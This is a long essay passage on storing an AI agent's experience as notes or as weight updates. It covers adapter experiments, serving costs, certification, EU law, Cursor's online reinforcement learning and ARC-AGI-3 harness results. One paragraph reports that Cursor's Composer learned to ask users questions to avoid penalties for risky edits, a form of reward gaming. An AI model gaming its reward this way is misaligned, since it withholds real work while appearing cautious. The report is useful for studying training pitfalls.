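*Externalise the Memory* (Tu, 2026) makes a more controlled comparison by giving the same model the same experience both as text and as changes to its weights. The task is to bring a simulated robot arm's hand within 5 centimetres of a cube. Gemma 4, an open model that has 31 billion weights and can read images, chooses where the hand should move and writes a short lesson after each attempt. When a new attempt begins, the harness looks for earlier attempts that started similarly and adds their lessons and first camera images to the context. The model succeeded in about 49 per cent of attempts with this memory and 22 per cent without it.

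Tu then trained four adapters on the actions the model had chosen while using its memory. They differed in what they learned to write before each action: nothing, the model's reasoning, the gist of the retrieved lessons, or both. Tu tested each adapter on 100 attempts without the stored lessons and 100 with them.

| What the adapter learned to write | Successes without stored lessons | Successes with stored lessons |
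|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 25 | 53 |
| Reasoning and actions | 15 | 49 |
| Gist of lessons and actions | 19 | 55 |
| Gist, reasoning and actions | 26 | 53 |
| No adapter | 22 (other starting positions) | 48 |

Tu pre-registered the main hypotheses and tests, fixing them before training any adapter. This keeps researchers from choosing whichever test gives the result they prefer. The main test of learning in the weights compared the adapter trained on everything with the one trained on actions only. The difference was one point, 26 successes against 25, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −11 to +13.

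The plan had set 10 points as the smallest gain that would count. Tu later calculated that with 100 attempts per adapter, a gain had to reach about 14 points to be statistically significant. The experiment therefore had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a real gain of 10 points, so Tu withdrew the claim that training had put the memory into the weights, but did not call it false.

The one-point difference shows only that adding the lessons' text to the training had no detectable effect. The adapter in the control group had learned from actions that the model chose while reading its lessons, so it had already received part of their benefit. The low success rates in the first column are better evidence that training transferred little, since no adapter did much better than the untrained model without memory.

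On identical weights, stored lessons raised the number of successes from 15 to 49, a gain of 34 points. Tu had not planned this comparison as a main test. The planned one compared the 49 successes with stored lessons to 26 for the adapter trained on everything, a statistically significant difference of 23 points. The 34-point gain was measured on the weakest adapter, but the other three gained 27, 28 and 36 points in follow-up tests that Tu also registered in advance. With the lessons in its context, the model did as well without an adapter as with one.

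Tu suggests that training captured the average correction, while the stored lessons supplied the right correction for each situation. Suppose half the starting positions need a correction of 2 centimetres and the other half need 10. A model that has learned only the average corrects by 6 every time and is always wrong. The first moves fit this explanation. All four adapters shifted their aim by similar amounts, while the aim varied much more between attempts when the model could read the lessons.

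A network can in principle learn a different correction for each camera image. Tu acknowledges that 992 rounds of successful examples may have been too few, or the adapters too small. The model also saw images alongside the lessons when it read them, while the adapters trained only on the text. The result is therefore evidence against this way of training, but it doesn't show what a method such as SDFT would achieve.

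On a harder task, in which two arms have separate goals, stored lessons raised the tested arm's successes only from 14 to 20 in 100, a difference that could be chance. The store held lessons from 100 attempts instead of 547. The harness supplied them only at the start, and nearly all the attempts that succeeded only with the lessons began with the hand close to its goal.

### Sorting experience

Tu's distinction between average and situation-specific knowledge suggests dividing experience between text and weights. In *Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights*, Wu, Ding and Huang (2026) tested such a division on agents that operate phone apps. They split the agents' past runs into four kinds of item and tried each kind both as notes and as training data, using three models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

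Two measurements describe each kind of item. Recurrence is the share of unrelated tasks in the same app that involve the item again. Dependence on the situation is higher when the item is useful only if the app is in the same state as before.

| Kind of item | Recurrence | Dependence on the situation | Worked better as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locator: where a button or field is | 0.39 | 0.10 | Training data, by 4.9 points |
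| Lesson: what worked after another action failed | 0.45 | 0.53 | Training data, by 1.5 points |
| State fact: what must hold before an action works | 0.32 | 0.56 | Notes, by 4.1 points |
| Procedure: a short series of steps | 0.05 | 0.66 | Notes, by 4.2 points |

Wu and colleagues fitted a simple rule to these results:

score = 11.29 × recurrence − 5.73 × dependence − 1.28

Items with a positive score go into the weights and the rest go into notes. Locators score about 2.5 and procedures about −4.5. When fitted on two of the models, the rule correctly predicted the better place for every kind of item on the third.

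In the simulated phone environment, the three models completed 19 per cent of new tasks on average without any stored experience. Storing all the experience in notes raised this to 28.5 per cent, and storing it all in the weights raised it to 28.0, so a comparison of whole systems would have shown almost no difference. Sorting the items between notes and weights by the rule gave 33.2 per cent, and sorting them the opposite way gave 24.3.

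The advantage of notes over weights depends partly on the training. When Wu and colleagues repeated each procedure eight times in the training data, that advantage shrank from 4.2 points to 0.8. Models may therefore learn procedures poorly in their weights mainly because each one appears too rarely in training to produce many weight updates.

Tu disagrees with Wu and colleagues about lessons. Lessons helped the robot only as text, but they helped the phone agents slightly more when stored in the weights than as text. Tu suggests that the phone agents' lessons may be general rules that hold in any situation. The measurements don't support this well, because lessons depended on the situation almost as much as state facts did. The two differed more in how often they recurred.

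Outdated training can also make new notes less effective. Wu and colleagues trained models on one version of a set of apps and then gave them notes on a newer version. The notes alone raised success by 3.3 points. With the outdated training added, the models did 2.7 to 12.7 points worse than with the notes alone. This favours text for anything likely to change, since a harness can replace a note without undoing earlier training.

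Weights have an advantage when there is a lot of experience with the same regularities. In *How To Train Your World Model*, Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning with retrieval for world models, which predict the results of possible actions so that an agent can choose between them. Fine-tuned world models led to better results in 15 of 20 combinations of model and environment. The environments included household tasks and online shopping. Retrieval did better with all four models in Chameleon, a game in which players give one-word clues and try to expose an impostor. Retrieval also needed less data, but fine-tuning kept gaining more as the data grew.

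Fine-tuning had an advantage partly because, as Ashok and colleagues found, the retriever often missed the most useful past cases. Combining fine-tuning with better retrieval worked best in 17 of the 20 settings. But when *Harness the Memory* (2026) compared ways of giving Qwen3-8B a memory, the method that used the weights ranked at or near the bottom on four sets of tests.

These results favour text when facts change, when an item applies only in particular situations, or when there are few examples. They favour weights for patterns that recur across many tasks, given enough training data. The annual reports may also favour weights, because their signal is spread thinly over many documents, but that evidence is much weaker.

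### Testing the theorem

None of these experiments tests the theorem's main prediction, that the number of notes an agent needs grows with the square of the number of concepts. The phone agents and the robot faced new tasks or starting positions, but nobody varied the number of concepts or measured accuracy on new pairs of concepts. Tu's result is some evidence against the broader claim that weights generalise and notes do not, since the notes helped far more in new attempts. But reaching for a cube from a new position doesn't require combining known concepts in a new way.

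Xu, Dai and Zhang propose a test in which an agent works in a field over several sessions, meets each concept only in isolation, and then answers questions that combine two or more concepts. They would compare four systems built on the same model: one that retrieves past cases, one that retrieves written rules, one that trains on its experience, and one that combines retrieval with training. Each would get the same examples and computing resources, and would answer the questions both with and without its notes.

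This experiment would show whether experience makes an agent better at new combinations, but not how the number of notes needed grows with the number of concepts. In the theorem, both systems learn from examples of pairs, whereas here they would see none before the final questions. To measure the growth, researchers would have to teach some of the pairs and repeat the experiment with, say, 50, 100 and 200 concepts. If a stayed at 60 per cent, each doubling should roughly quadruple the number of notes needed to reach 90 per cent.

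The outcome could depend on the choice of model. A small model with its reasoning switched off might well stay at 60 per cent on unseen pairs, as the theorem assumes. A leading reasoning model could work out the same rule from a few examples and would then need hardly any notes.

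## Why providers keep deployed weights fixed

Providers change W with every new version of a model, and they could also train on each day's conversations between versions. Catastrophic forgetting is a technical obstacle, but the experiments with small models showed that it is not an absolute one. The other reasons for keeping W fixed between versions are mostly cost and choice.

Training the baker's rule into shared weights can also make the model's answers wrong for customers of ordinary bakeries. The provider could train the model to apply the rule only when the context shows that she is asking, but a harness that can identify her can insert the rule as a note instead. A model therefore needs either text or private weights to learn about one person.

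### What private weights would cost

Providers keep the cost of each reply low by serving many users in one batch. To produce a token, the processors have to read the weights from memory, which often takes longer than the calculation. If 100 users share the same weights, the processors can produce a token for each of them after reading the weights once.

A model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte at one byte per weight, so private copies for 100 users would take up 100 terabytes. Adapters are far smaller. A rank-16 adapter for an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix consists of two tables with 8,192 × 16 numbers each, or 262,144 in total. The matrix has 67.1 million numbers, so the adapter is 1/256 of its size, or about 0.4 per cent. At the same ratio, an adapter for the whole model would take up about 3.9 gigabytes.

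| Serving 100 users in one batch | Memory for weights | Read from memory per token |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 1 TB | 10 GB |
| One shared model and 100 adapters | 1.39 TB | 13.9 GB |
| 100 private copies | 100 TB | 1,000 GB |

The adapters add only 0.4 per cent to the computation but 39 per cent to the data the processors must read. With 256 users in a batch, the processors would read as much adapter data as model data. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which narrows the gap between the two in the amount read but not in the amount stored.

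Transformer compares an adapter's size to that of a short phone video, which is realistic for smaller models or for adapters that cover only some matrices. In 2023, Sheng and colleagues built S-LoRA, a program that could serve thousands of adapters for a small language model from a single graphics processor. It kept the adapters in ordinary memory and loaded only those in use. Cost therefore rules out giving every user a private copy of a very large model, but not a private adapter.

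Adapters have running costs too. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, the usual defence of inefficient training is that the developer pays once and spreads the cost over billions of user sessions. The cost of training the baker's adapter would be spread over her sessions alone. Her adapter would also fit only the weights it was trained on, so she would need a new one for each new version of the model. Notes are easier to carry over, as the bank experiment showed when two different models used each other's notes. Datawizz (2026), which sells software for retraining models, advertises a partial remedy in which customers keep the corrections and outcomes from earlier use and train the next model on them.

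### What a test result refers to

Before releasing a model, a developer measures its abilities and has people try to provoke harmful answers. The results apply to the weights that were tested. After an update, the deployed model is only similar to the tested one, and someone has to find out how similar. Transformer reports that the computer scientist Yejin Choi made this point at Davos in January 2026, warning that if models keep learning after deployment, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore".

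Giving each user private weights would multiply the problem, because a million users would have a million slightly different models. Fixed weights also help developers investigate complaints, since they can reproduce the probabilities behind a bad answer by running the same W on the same context. If the model changed every night, they would need an archive of old weights to do this.

A product's behaviour can still change when the model's weights are frozen. A harness that adds notes changes the context c, and testing the model without those notes does not show how it behaves with them. Notes do have the advantage that a person can read, compare and remove them.

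In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) call the loss of certification the main drawback of continual learning in deployment, more important than computing time. Benchmark reports, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to one released file, and ordinary training replaces that file. This ranking is their judgement, not a measurement of what holds providers back.

Their remedy uses rounding. Developers often store each weight in 4 bits, which allows only 16 codes, and a block of weights shares a scale. Suppose neighbouring codes in one block stand for 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so that any value between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.3. The method trains the weight only within that interval, perhaps moving it to 0.33. Rounding it again gives 0.3, so the provider can always recover the released file. The update is a separate file that the provider can subtract.

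The evidence for recovery is good. In two runs with a model of 8 billion weights, all 6.9 billion weights under the constraint returned to their stored codes after each of six updates. But users receive the model with 0.33, which gives different answers from the one with 0.3. Liu and colleagues say they do not claim that the original tests carry over to it. In their own results, scores fell over a series of six tasks, by 13.7 points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, and by 3.0 to 4.7 points on three other tests.

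The file also changes often. After every second task in these runs, the program rounded the updated weights again to make room for more learning. In a model of this size, that changed about a third of the stored codes each time, producing a new file that would have to go through the approvals again. Even with this repeated rounding, in one run the model's score on a new task right after training on it fell from 0.76 on the first task to 0.38 on the last.

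Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary adapter also leaves the released file untouched if the provider keeps it separate. They argue that their stricter method limits the damage from training. Moving an adapter's changes back inside the intervals reduced forgetting in all sixteen runs where training had gone normally and a comparison was possible. It made the damage worse when training had already gone out of control. A provider using the method can therefore reliably return to the tested model, but has no assurance about how the updated model will behave.

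### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act allows systems to keep learning after deployment. Article 3 defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness" after deployment, so the definition covers both frozen and changing systems. Stricter rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those for selecting job applicants or judging a person's creditworthiness. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

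Under Article 15, the provider of a high-risk system that continues to learn must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later operation. For instance, a hiring system might recommend mostly applicants from one university and then train on the careers of the people it helped to select.

Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Under Article 3, a modification is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43 exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment.

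A bank could therefore describe a monthly update in advance, including the data it will use and the limits within which performance may vary. The bank would find it much harder to describe what a system will learn from whatever its users tell it. The kind of recoverable file that Liu and colleagues propose does not settle the legal question either, because the Act's test concerns the system's compliance and purpose, not its stored bits.

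Article 3 has applied since 2 February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas the Act lists, including hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The Act cannot explain the present practice, because providers froze their models long before any of these dates and a general chat assistant is usually not a high-risk system. It may, however, discourage updates in some future products.

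### Other people's data

Shared weights can pass information from one user to another. If a provider trained them on the baker's invoices, a stranger might later get the model to produce a customer's address. Filtering the data lowers this risk, but a filter can miss private details.

Updating deployed weights would also make information harder to delete. A harness can instantly erase a note containing an address, but an address learned in training isn't stored in one separate place, because an update changes many weights and each of them also affects other answers. The safest remedy is to return to a version from before the model learned the address and repeat the later training without it, which is expensive if the provider updates every day. Hostile input could also do lasting harm to all users if the model learned from it, whereas in a frozen model without memory its effect ends with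 the session.

These are strong reasons against training shared weights on raw conversations, but weaker ones against private adapters, because each adapter serves only the person whose data it contains and the provider can delete it entirely. However, keeping adapters private also prevents the provider from using most of what it could learn from one user to help others.

### Learning between versions

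Data from use does affect the weights of later versions, usually after a delay of months. Providers collect conversations and ratings, select and clean them, and add them to the training data. A user's approval of an answer therefore does not change the model that gave it, but may slightly influence a later version. OpenAI has long trained on consumers' conversations unless they opt out, and Anthropic adopted a similar policy in 2025.

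The delay gives the provider time to remove private or hostile material and to test the result. It also means individual lessons mostly disappear. The baker's correction would be one example among millions, in most of which a dozen means twelve.

Jain (2025) writes in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the programming editor Cursor sends out new weights several times a day, while most other providers train on fixed data sets or pay people to label data, and release a named model every few months.

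### Updates every few hours

Cursor's completion model, Tab, predicts what a programmer will do next and may show a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing a key. In September 2025 it handled over 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains it by reinforcement learning on the users' decisions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

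0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore favours a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent.

The update calculation assumes that the suggestions came from the model being trained, so after each update Cursor has to release the new weights and collect fresh reactions before the next one. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours, or about 25 to 33 million requests at 400 million a day.

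Jain reports that the new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accepted them 28 per cent more often. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If users had accepted 30 of 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79. The model mainly learned when to show nothing, which helps programmers but is a narrow kind of learning.

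*A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), from the developers of the RLinf training library, calls Tab the first successful use of this method in a production service. That could be true only of language models, because the algorithms that choose social media posts have adapted to their users for years.

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar process for Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks:

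1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current weights.
2. It turns the users' reactions into rewards.
3. It calculates an update to all the weights.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests and looks for significant losses.
5. If there are none, it releases the new weights.

The whole process takes about five hours. In a comparative test with real users, the model's edits remained in the code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent, and waiting time fell by 10.3 per cent. The gains are modest, and Cursor reported them for its own product without a margin of error.

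Learning from users' reactions also introduced faults. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so these calls never received a negative reward. Training then made them more common on tasks where the model was likely to fail. A second fault, which was harder to see, arose because part of the reward depended on the model's edits to the code. Asking the user a question carried no risk of a penalty, so the model began to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

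Composer shows that testing alone does not force a provider to keep weights fixed for months, because automatic tests can fit into a five-hour cycle. Human safety reviews and outside approvals usually cannot, so frequent updates are easiest where each update does not need a new review. Frequent updates may also suit programming because developers can run code and often see quickly when it is wrong.

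The amount of data in each round also explains why Cursor trains one model for everybody. Someone who exchanged 10,000 tokens a day with Composer would need about 270 years to produce a billion tokens. Jackson and colleagues are looking into versions for particular organisations, which produce more data than one person.

There is weaker evidence that xAI trains its model Grok 4.20 on how people use it. Elon Musk promised weekly improvements to the model, and Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live*, a post on a retailer's blog, infers such training. But xAI could also make weekly improvements by changing the model's instructions or tools, so the promise alone is poor evidence of new weights.

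### Weights for one organisation or one person

Large providers do offer separate training to business customers. Google's Vertex AI lets them train adapters for its Gemini models. In November 2026, Microsoft added reinforcement learning on a customer's own data to Foundry, its platform for building AI applications (Dotson, 2026, *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*). The customer's experts can also rate records of an agent's work, and each improved version becomes the baseline for the next. These services adapt a model to an organisation's data and tasks, but none gives each employee a model that learns from that employee's conversations.

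Engram (2026), a company that started with $98 million in funding, trains a compact memory for each customer and is testing its models within Microsoft 365. One of its founders, Sabri Eyuboglu, created Cartridges, the method that replaces a long text with a trained block of keys and values. He argues against relying on text alone because of the storage it requires. When a model reads a 70,000-word contract, about 400 kilobytes of text, the keys and values can take up more than 100 gigabytes. Engram does this reading once, in advance, and claims that its models match or outperform leading ones with up to 100 times fewer tokens. This approach makes sense for a large collection of documents that many employees consult every day, but it would save little for the baker's one-line rule, which adds only a few tokens to a prompt.

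According to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*, Engram's research with the legal software company Harvey combines knowledge in the weights with structured notes and document search. Engram's product therefore does not learn only by changing its weights.

No major provider appears to have offered individual users automatic weight updates by December 2026. According to Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, ChatGPT personalises its answers by storing details about its users, and Claude Code does so by keeping notes on their preferences and feedback. Both are forms of external memory. The small company Personal AI does train a model on each user's own data, according to a profile by YesPress, but that model has only about 120 million weights. At one byte each, they take up 120 megabytes, far less than the adapter for a trillion-weight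 model in the calculation above. Private weights are affordable at that size, but such a small model cannot match the general abilities of a large one.

Private weights may also add little for simple preferences. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Zervas (2026) estimated users' preferences and used them to choose between finished answers from several models. These choices had a predicted win rate of 65 per cent against the model that was best on average, compared with 54 per cent for choices that ignored the user. Stating the preferences in the prompt of the best-on-average model worked about as well as the personalised choices. Zervas did not test weight updates, and a taste for short answers is easier to put into words than a skill. But if a few lines of text already give most users the benefits they notice, a provider has little commercial reason to train,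 test and store separate weights for each of them.

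## How to tell whether a capability belongs to the model or to the deployment

A user who prefers short answers and gets them from her assistant has no reason to care whether her preference is stored in a note or in the weights. The distinction matters to a developer deciding what to repair and to anyone forecasting what the next model will do. Even with a complete record of a run, these people may disagree about whether "the model" succeeded, because they use the phrase to mean different things.

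### Three senses of "the model can do it"

By the strictest definition, a model has a capability if it succeeds unaided, with only its weights and the text of the task. Applying this definition requires deciding what counts as aid. The best planning results all depended on written reasoning. The model writes that reasoning itself, but a program has to feed every token back in and decide when to stop. Most evaluators count the reasoning text as the model's own work. If they counted it as aid, they could credit language models with little planning ability.

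The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin proposed a more generous reading in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). A sleeping pianist still has the ability to play, because she would play if she tried in normal conditions. In their rough formulation, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and much of the paper is about what "trying" could mean for a program. On this account, a single result is weak evidence either way, because a failure may come from a confusing prompt or a low token limit, and a success may be luck.

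*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring abilities between models, gives a similar definition that an evaluator can measure. A model has a capability if its average score over many questions and prompts is clearly above a baseline and stays there when the wording changes slightly. The paper calls an ability latent if prompting, or changing the network's internal activity while it runs, can bring it out, and absent if the model needs further training first. By this definition, GPT-4o's score on Blocksworld hardly counts as a planning capability, because it collapsed when the names changed.

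The weak point of any conditional account of capability is the choice of conditions. GPT-4.1-mini made a million correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but every call included the rule for choosing the move, so the result doesn't show that the model can plan. The conditions can reasonably include a clear instruction, a readable format and enough room to reason, but they shouldn't supply the part of the task being tested.

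The third reading counts the success of the whole system. It suits the baker, who only wants correct invoices.

| Case | Unaided | Under suitable conditions | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons in writing and produces a valid plan | Yes, if its own reasoning text is allowed | Yes | Yes |
| A model describes a puzzle and a solver finds the plan | No | Not shown | Yes |
| A frozen model answers 52 because the harness saved the baker's rule | No | Only if the conditions may include saved notes | Yes |
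| A retrained model answers 52 without notes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under all three readings, the best planning results belong to the model, because the model itself finds the sequence of actions. The readings give different answers for persistent learning, where the harness supplies the disputed part, storage.

In the last row, the new weights W′ contain the rule, but a separate training program produced them from W. That program is as external to the network as the harness that saves notes. If "unaided" excludes both, no ordinary transformer can learn persistently, however well its updates work. Designs such as Hope come closer to learning unaided, since updating is part of how the network runs.

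The opposite problem arises if the suitable conditions include training, because almost any network would then have almost any capability that someone could train into it. By the same reasoning, a person who could learn Portuguese in a year would already speak it. It is clearer to attribute knowledge of the rule to W′, and the ability to acquire such rules to the network together with its update procedure.

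### Otto's notebook

Whether a saved note can count as something the system knows is a version of an older question about people. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries and goes there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

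They don't extend this to every book on a shelf. Otto has the notebook with him whenever he needs it, finds the entry easily and trusts it without checking. He also accepted the information when he wrote it down, though they are less sure that this last condition is necessary.

By these standards, a short file that the harness pastes into every session is a good candidate for memory, because it is always there and the model normally acts on it. A large store behind a search program is a weaker candidate, because the search may miss the right note. Otto's notebook would also stop resembling memory if he often failed to find the right page.

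The most obvious objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and learns where the museum is by reading it. Clark and Chalmers reply that this adds a needless step, since we don't explain Inga's walk to the museum by saying that she believed the address was in her memory and then looked it up there.

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that something can be closely causally connected to a thinking process without being part of it. They also argue that thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas marks in a notebook get their meaning only from how people read them. Robert Rupert's more empirical objection is that human memory has characteristic strengths and faults that an ordinary notebook lacks, such as retaining words better when a person came up with them than when she read them. A science of memory therefore gains little by treating the two as one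 kind of thing. He thinks it is enough to say that Otto's mind makes heavy use of a notebook.

A language model has no boundary as clear as Otto's skull. Its written reasoning is outside the weights, just as a saved note is, and the model reads both in the same way. A critic who excludes notes because they are outside the network would also have to exclude written reasoning, and with it most planning. The critic could reply that the model writes its reasoning during the task, while the note came from an earlier session. That difference is real, but it is a strange reason to exclude notes from *persistent* learning, which requires information from an earlier session.

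Rupert's point applies better here. A note and a weight update behave differently, as the robot and phone experiments showed, so calling both "memory" hides differences that developers need to know about. Even if Clark and Chalmers are right, their example concerns a belief. It supports saying that the model and its harness together know the size of the baker's dozen, but it doesn't extend to skills that nobody can put into words.

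### When help hides a weakness

Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned more with the weaknesses that outside help can hide than with where a mind ends. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and include among them long contexts and retrieval from outside documents. With retrieval, a model can answer correctly even if it cannot reliably recall what it learned in training or has no lasting memory of its own experience. They warn that people who mistake these workarounds for real breadth will misjudge when artificial general intelligence will arrive.

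The complaint that a workaround masks a missing ability is strongest where the workaround fails but the ability itself would not. For example, a student who passes every exam with a calculator may still be unable to estimate whether a bill is plausible. But if a harness supplies the right note whenever the model needs one, there is little left for it to mask. Xu, Dai and Zhang's remark that a frozen agent without its notes is back at its first day has the same limit. Both complaints can be tested once someone specifies the situations in which the help should fail.

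### Four tests

Let S(m, h) be the share of tasks that model m solves in harness h. An evaluator can change either the model or the harness while holding the other fixed, or move the notes.

| Test | If success changes | If success stays about the same |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, different harness | Deployment accounts for the difference, and the weights are good enough for the higher score | The change in harness does not address what holds the model back |
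| Same harness, different model | Something in the models accounts for the difference, at least in this harness | Both models can do what is left to them, or both lack the same thing |
| Notes withheld | The part of the gain that disappears depended on the notes | The weights hold the gain, or the notes never helped |
| Notes given to another model | The text carries something that a different network can use | The notes suit only their author, or the second model cannot apply them |

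A higher score in a new harness does not by itself show that the model found the plan, since a solver in the harness may have found it. The evaluator has to check what the harness contributed. The comparison also has to use the same tasks and similar limits on time and tokens, which published comparisons often do not.

Two models may perform differently in the same harness because of their training, architecture or size, or because the harness suits one better than the other. For example, a harness built around one developer's model may use message formats that were rare in another model's training data.

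Withholding the notes from a frozen model only measures how much they helped. The test is essential for a system that both keeps notes and changes its weights. With Tu's adapters, for example, it suggested that training had stored little of the gain in the weights.

False notes make this test more informative. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, measures success on a task in three conditions: with its prerequisites left alone, with correct ones supplied, and with corrupted ones supplied. The baker's version would be

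P("52" | no note), P("52" | true note), P("52" | false note)

where the false note gives her dozen as eleven. A frozen model that reads its notes should answer 52 with the true note and 44 with the false one. If a retrained model still answers 52 with the false note, the rule is in its weights. An answer of 44 would be ambiguous, because the model might know the rule and defer to the note anyway.

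Giving one model's notes to a second model separates the lesson from the model that learned it, but only if the tasks are new. The bank experiment, in which Mistral and Claude exchanged notes, did not use new tasks.

### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3, which the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, has produced the largest public set of results for the first two tests. An agent plays an unfamiliar game on a 64-by-64 grid without instructions, and has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score compares the number of actions the agent uses with the number people needed, so an agent that eventually succeeds by trying random actions still scores low. The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles.

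Each game has several levels, and what an agent learns on one level helps it on the next. The agent learns this in context, so none of it carries over to the next game unless a harness saves it. A model could therefore get a perfect score on the games and still get a zero for long-term storage, the score Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All three models used what ARC Prize now calls the Standard harness, a minimal interface that works the same way for every provider and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward.

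This is the test with the same harness and a different model, and better models account for most of the rise to 62.7 per cent. The developers do not publish enough to show whether architecture or training improved the models. Some of the gain could also come from training on similar games. ARC Prize uses unpublished games for these scores and requires providers not to retain them, but it acknowledges that some may leak over time because the games pass through the providers' systems.

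### Two settings

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and pointed to two features of the official harness (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so although the model could see its past moves and brief notes, it had to interpret the game afresh each time. Second, once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part.

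OpenAI kept the model's reasoning in the context and used compaction, which summarises old context instead of cutting it. Both are standard settings in its products, and it trains its models to work with them. On the 25 public games, the same model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on these games.

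According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but its experiment still shows that the lower one understated what these weights can do. Human players keep their train of thought between moves, so the official harness imposed a handicap that the human baseline did not have.

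By September, ARC Prize had added a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses each provider's own features for managing context. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
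| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Provider Adapter does not propose moves, explain the rules or search for a solution, so Astra does the exploring and planning itself. On the conditional account, which is the most sensible one here, Astra can play these games, but the Standard harness prevents it from doing so consistently. ARC Prize keeps the stricter test because it expects a future general intelligence to succeed under those conditions too. That is a legitimate demand, but the stricter test also measures how well a model chooses what to write in its notes.

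It is uncertain which of the two features matters more, because neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize gives scores with only one of them switched on. With reasoning effort set to none, there should be little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the score still rises from 35.2 to 96.7 per cent. This suggests that the rise comes from compaction or some other difference in how the two harnesses handle the history. ARC Prize scores a single run per setting, so small differences, such as 98.6 against 99.9 per cent, may be due to chance.

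### The missing comparison

Many reports compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. The news site TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did too. The two scores come from different models in different harnesses. To separate the effects of model and harness, someone would have to run the older model in the Provider Adapter on the same unpublished games.

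| | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, context compacted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unpublished games | 7.8% | Missing |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, unpublished games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

OpenAI's result on the public games is a poor substitute. ARC Prize considers the public games harder and expects models to score lower on them, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on them, so nobody can confidently convert 38.3 per cent into a score on the other set.

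Later results show that systems from three developers now play these games nearly perfectly, but not how far the Standard score has risen since September. ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to November 2026, lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46 per cent in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and GPT-6.2 at 100 in November. It does not label the harness. Its score for GPT-6, 99.95 per cent, is far above Astra's best Standard score and almost certainly comes from the Provider Adapter, while GPT-5.6 is still listed at 7.78. Readers who compare scores down the column will therefore repeat the faulty comparison.

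Not every recent model has caught up. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 2.55 per cent in November, despite scoring 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, the foundation's first set of puzzles.

### Why the shares do not add up

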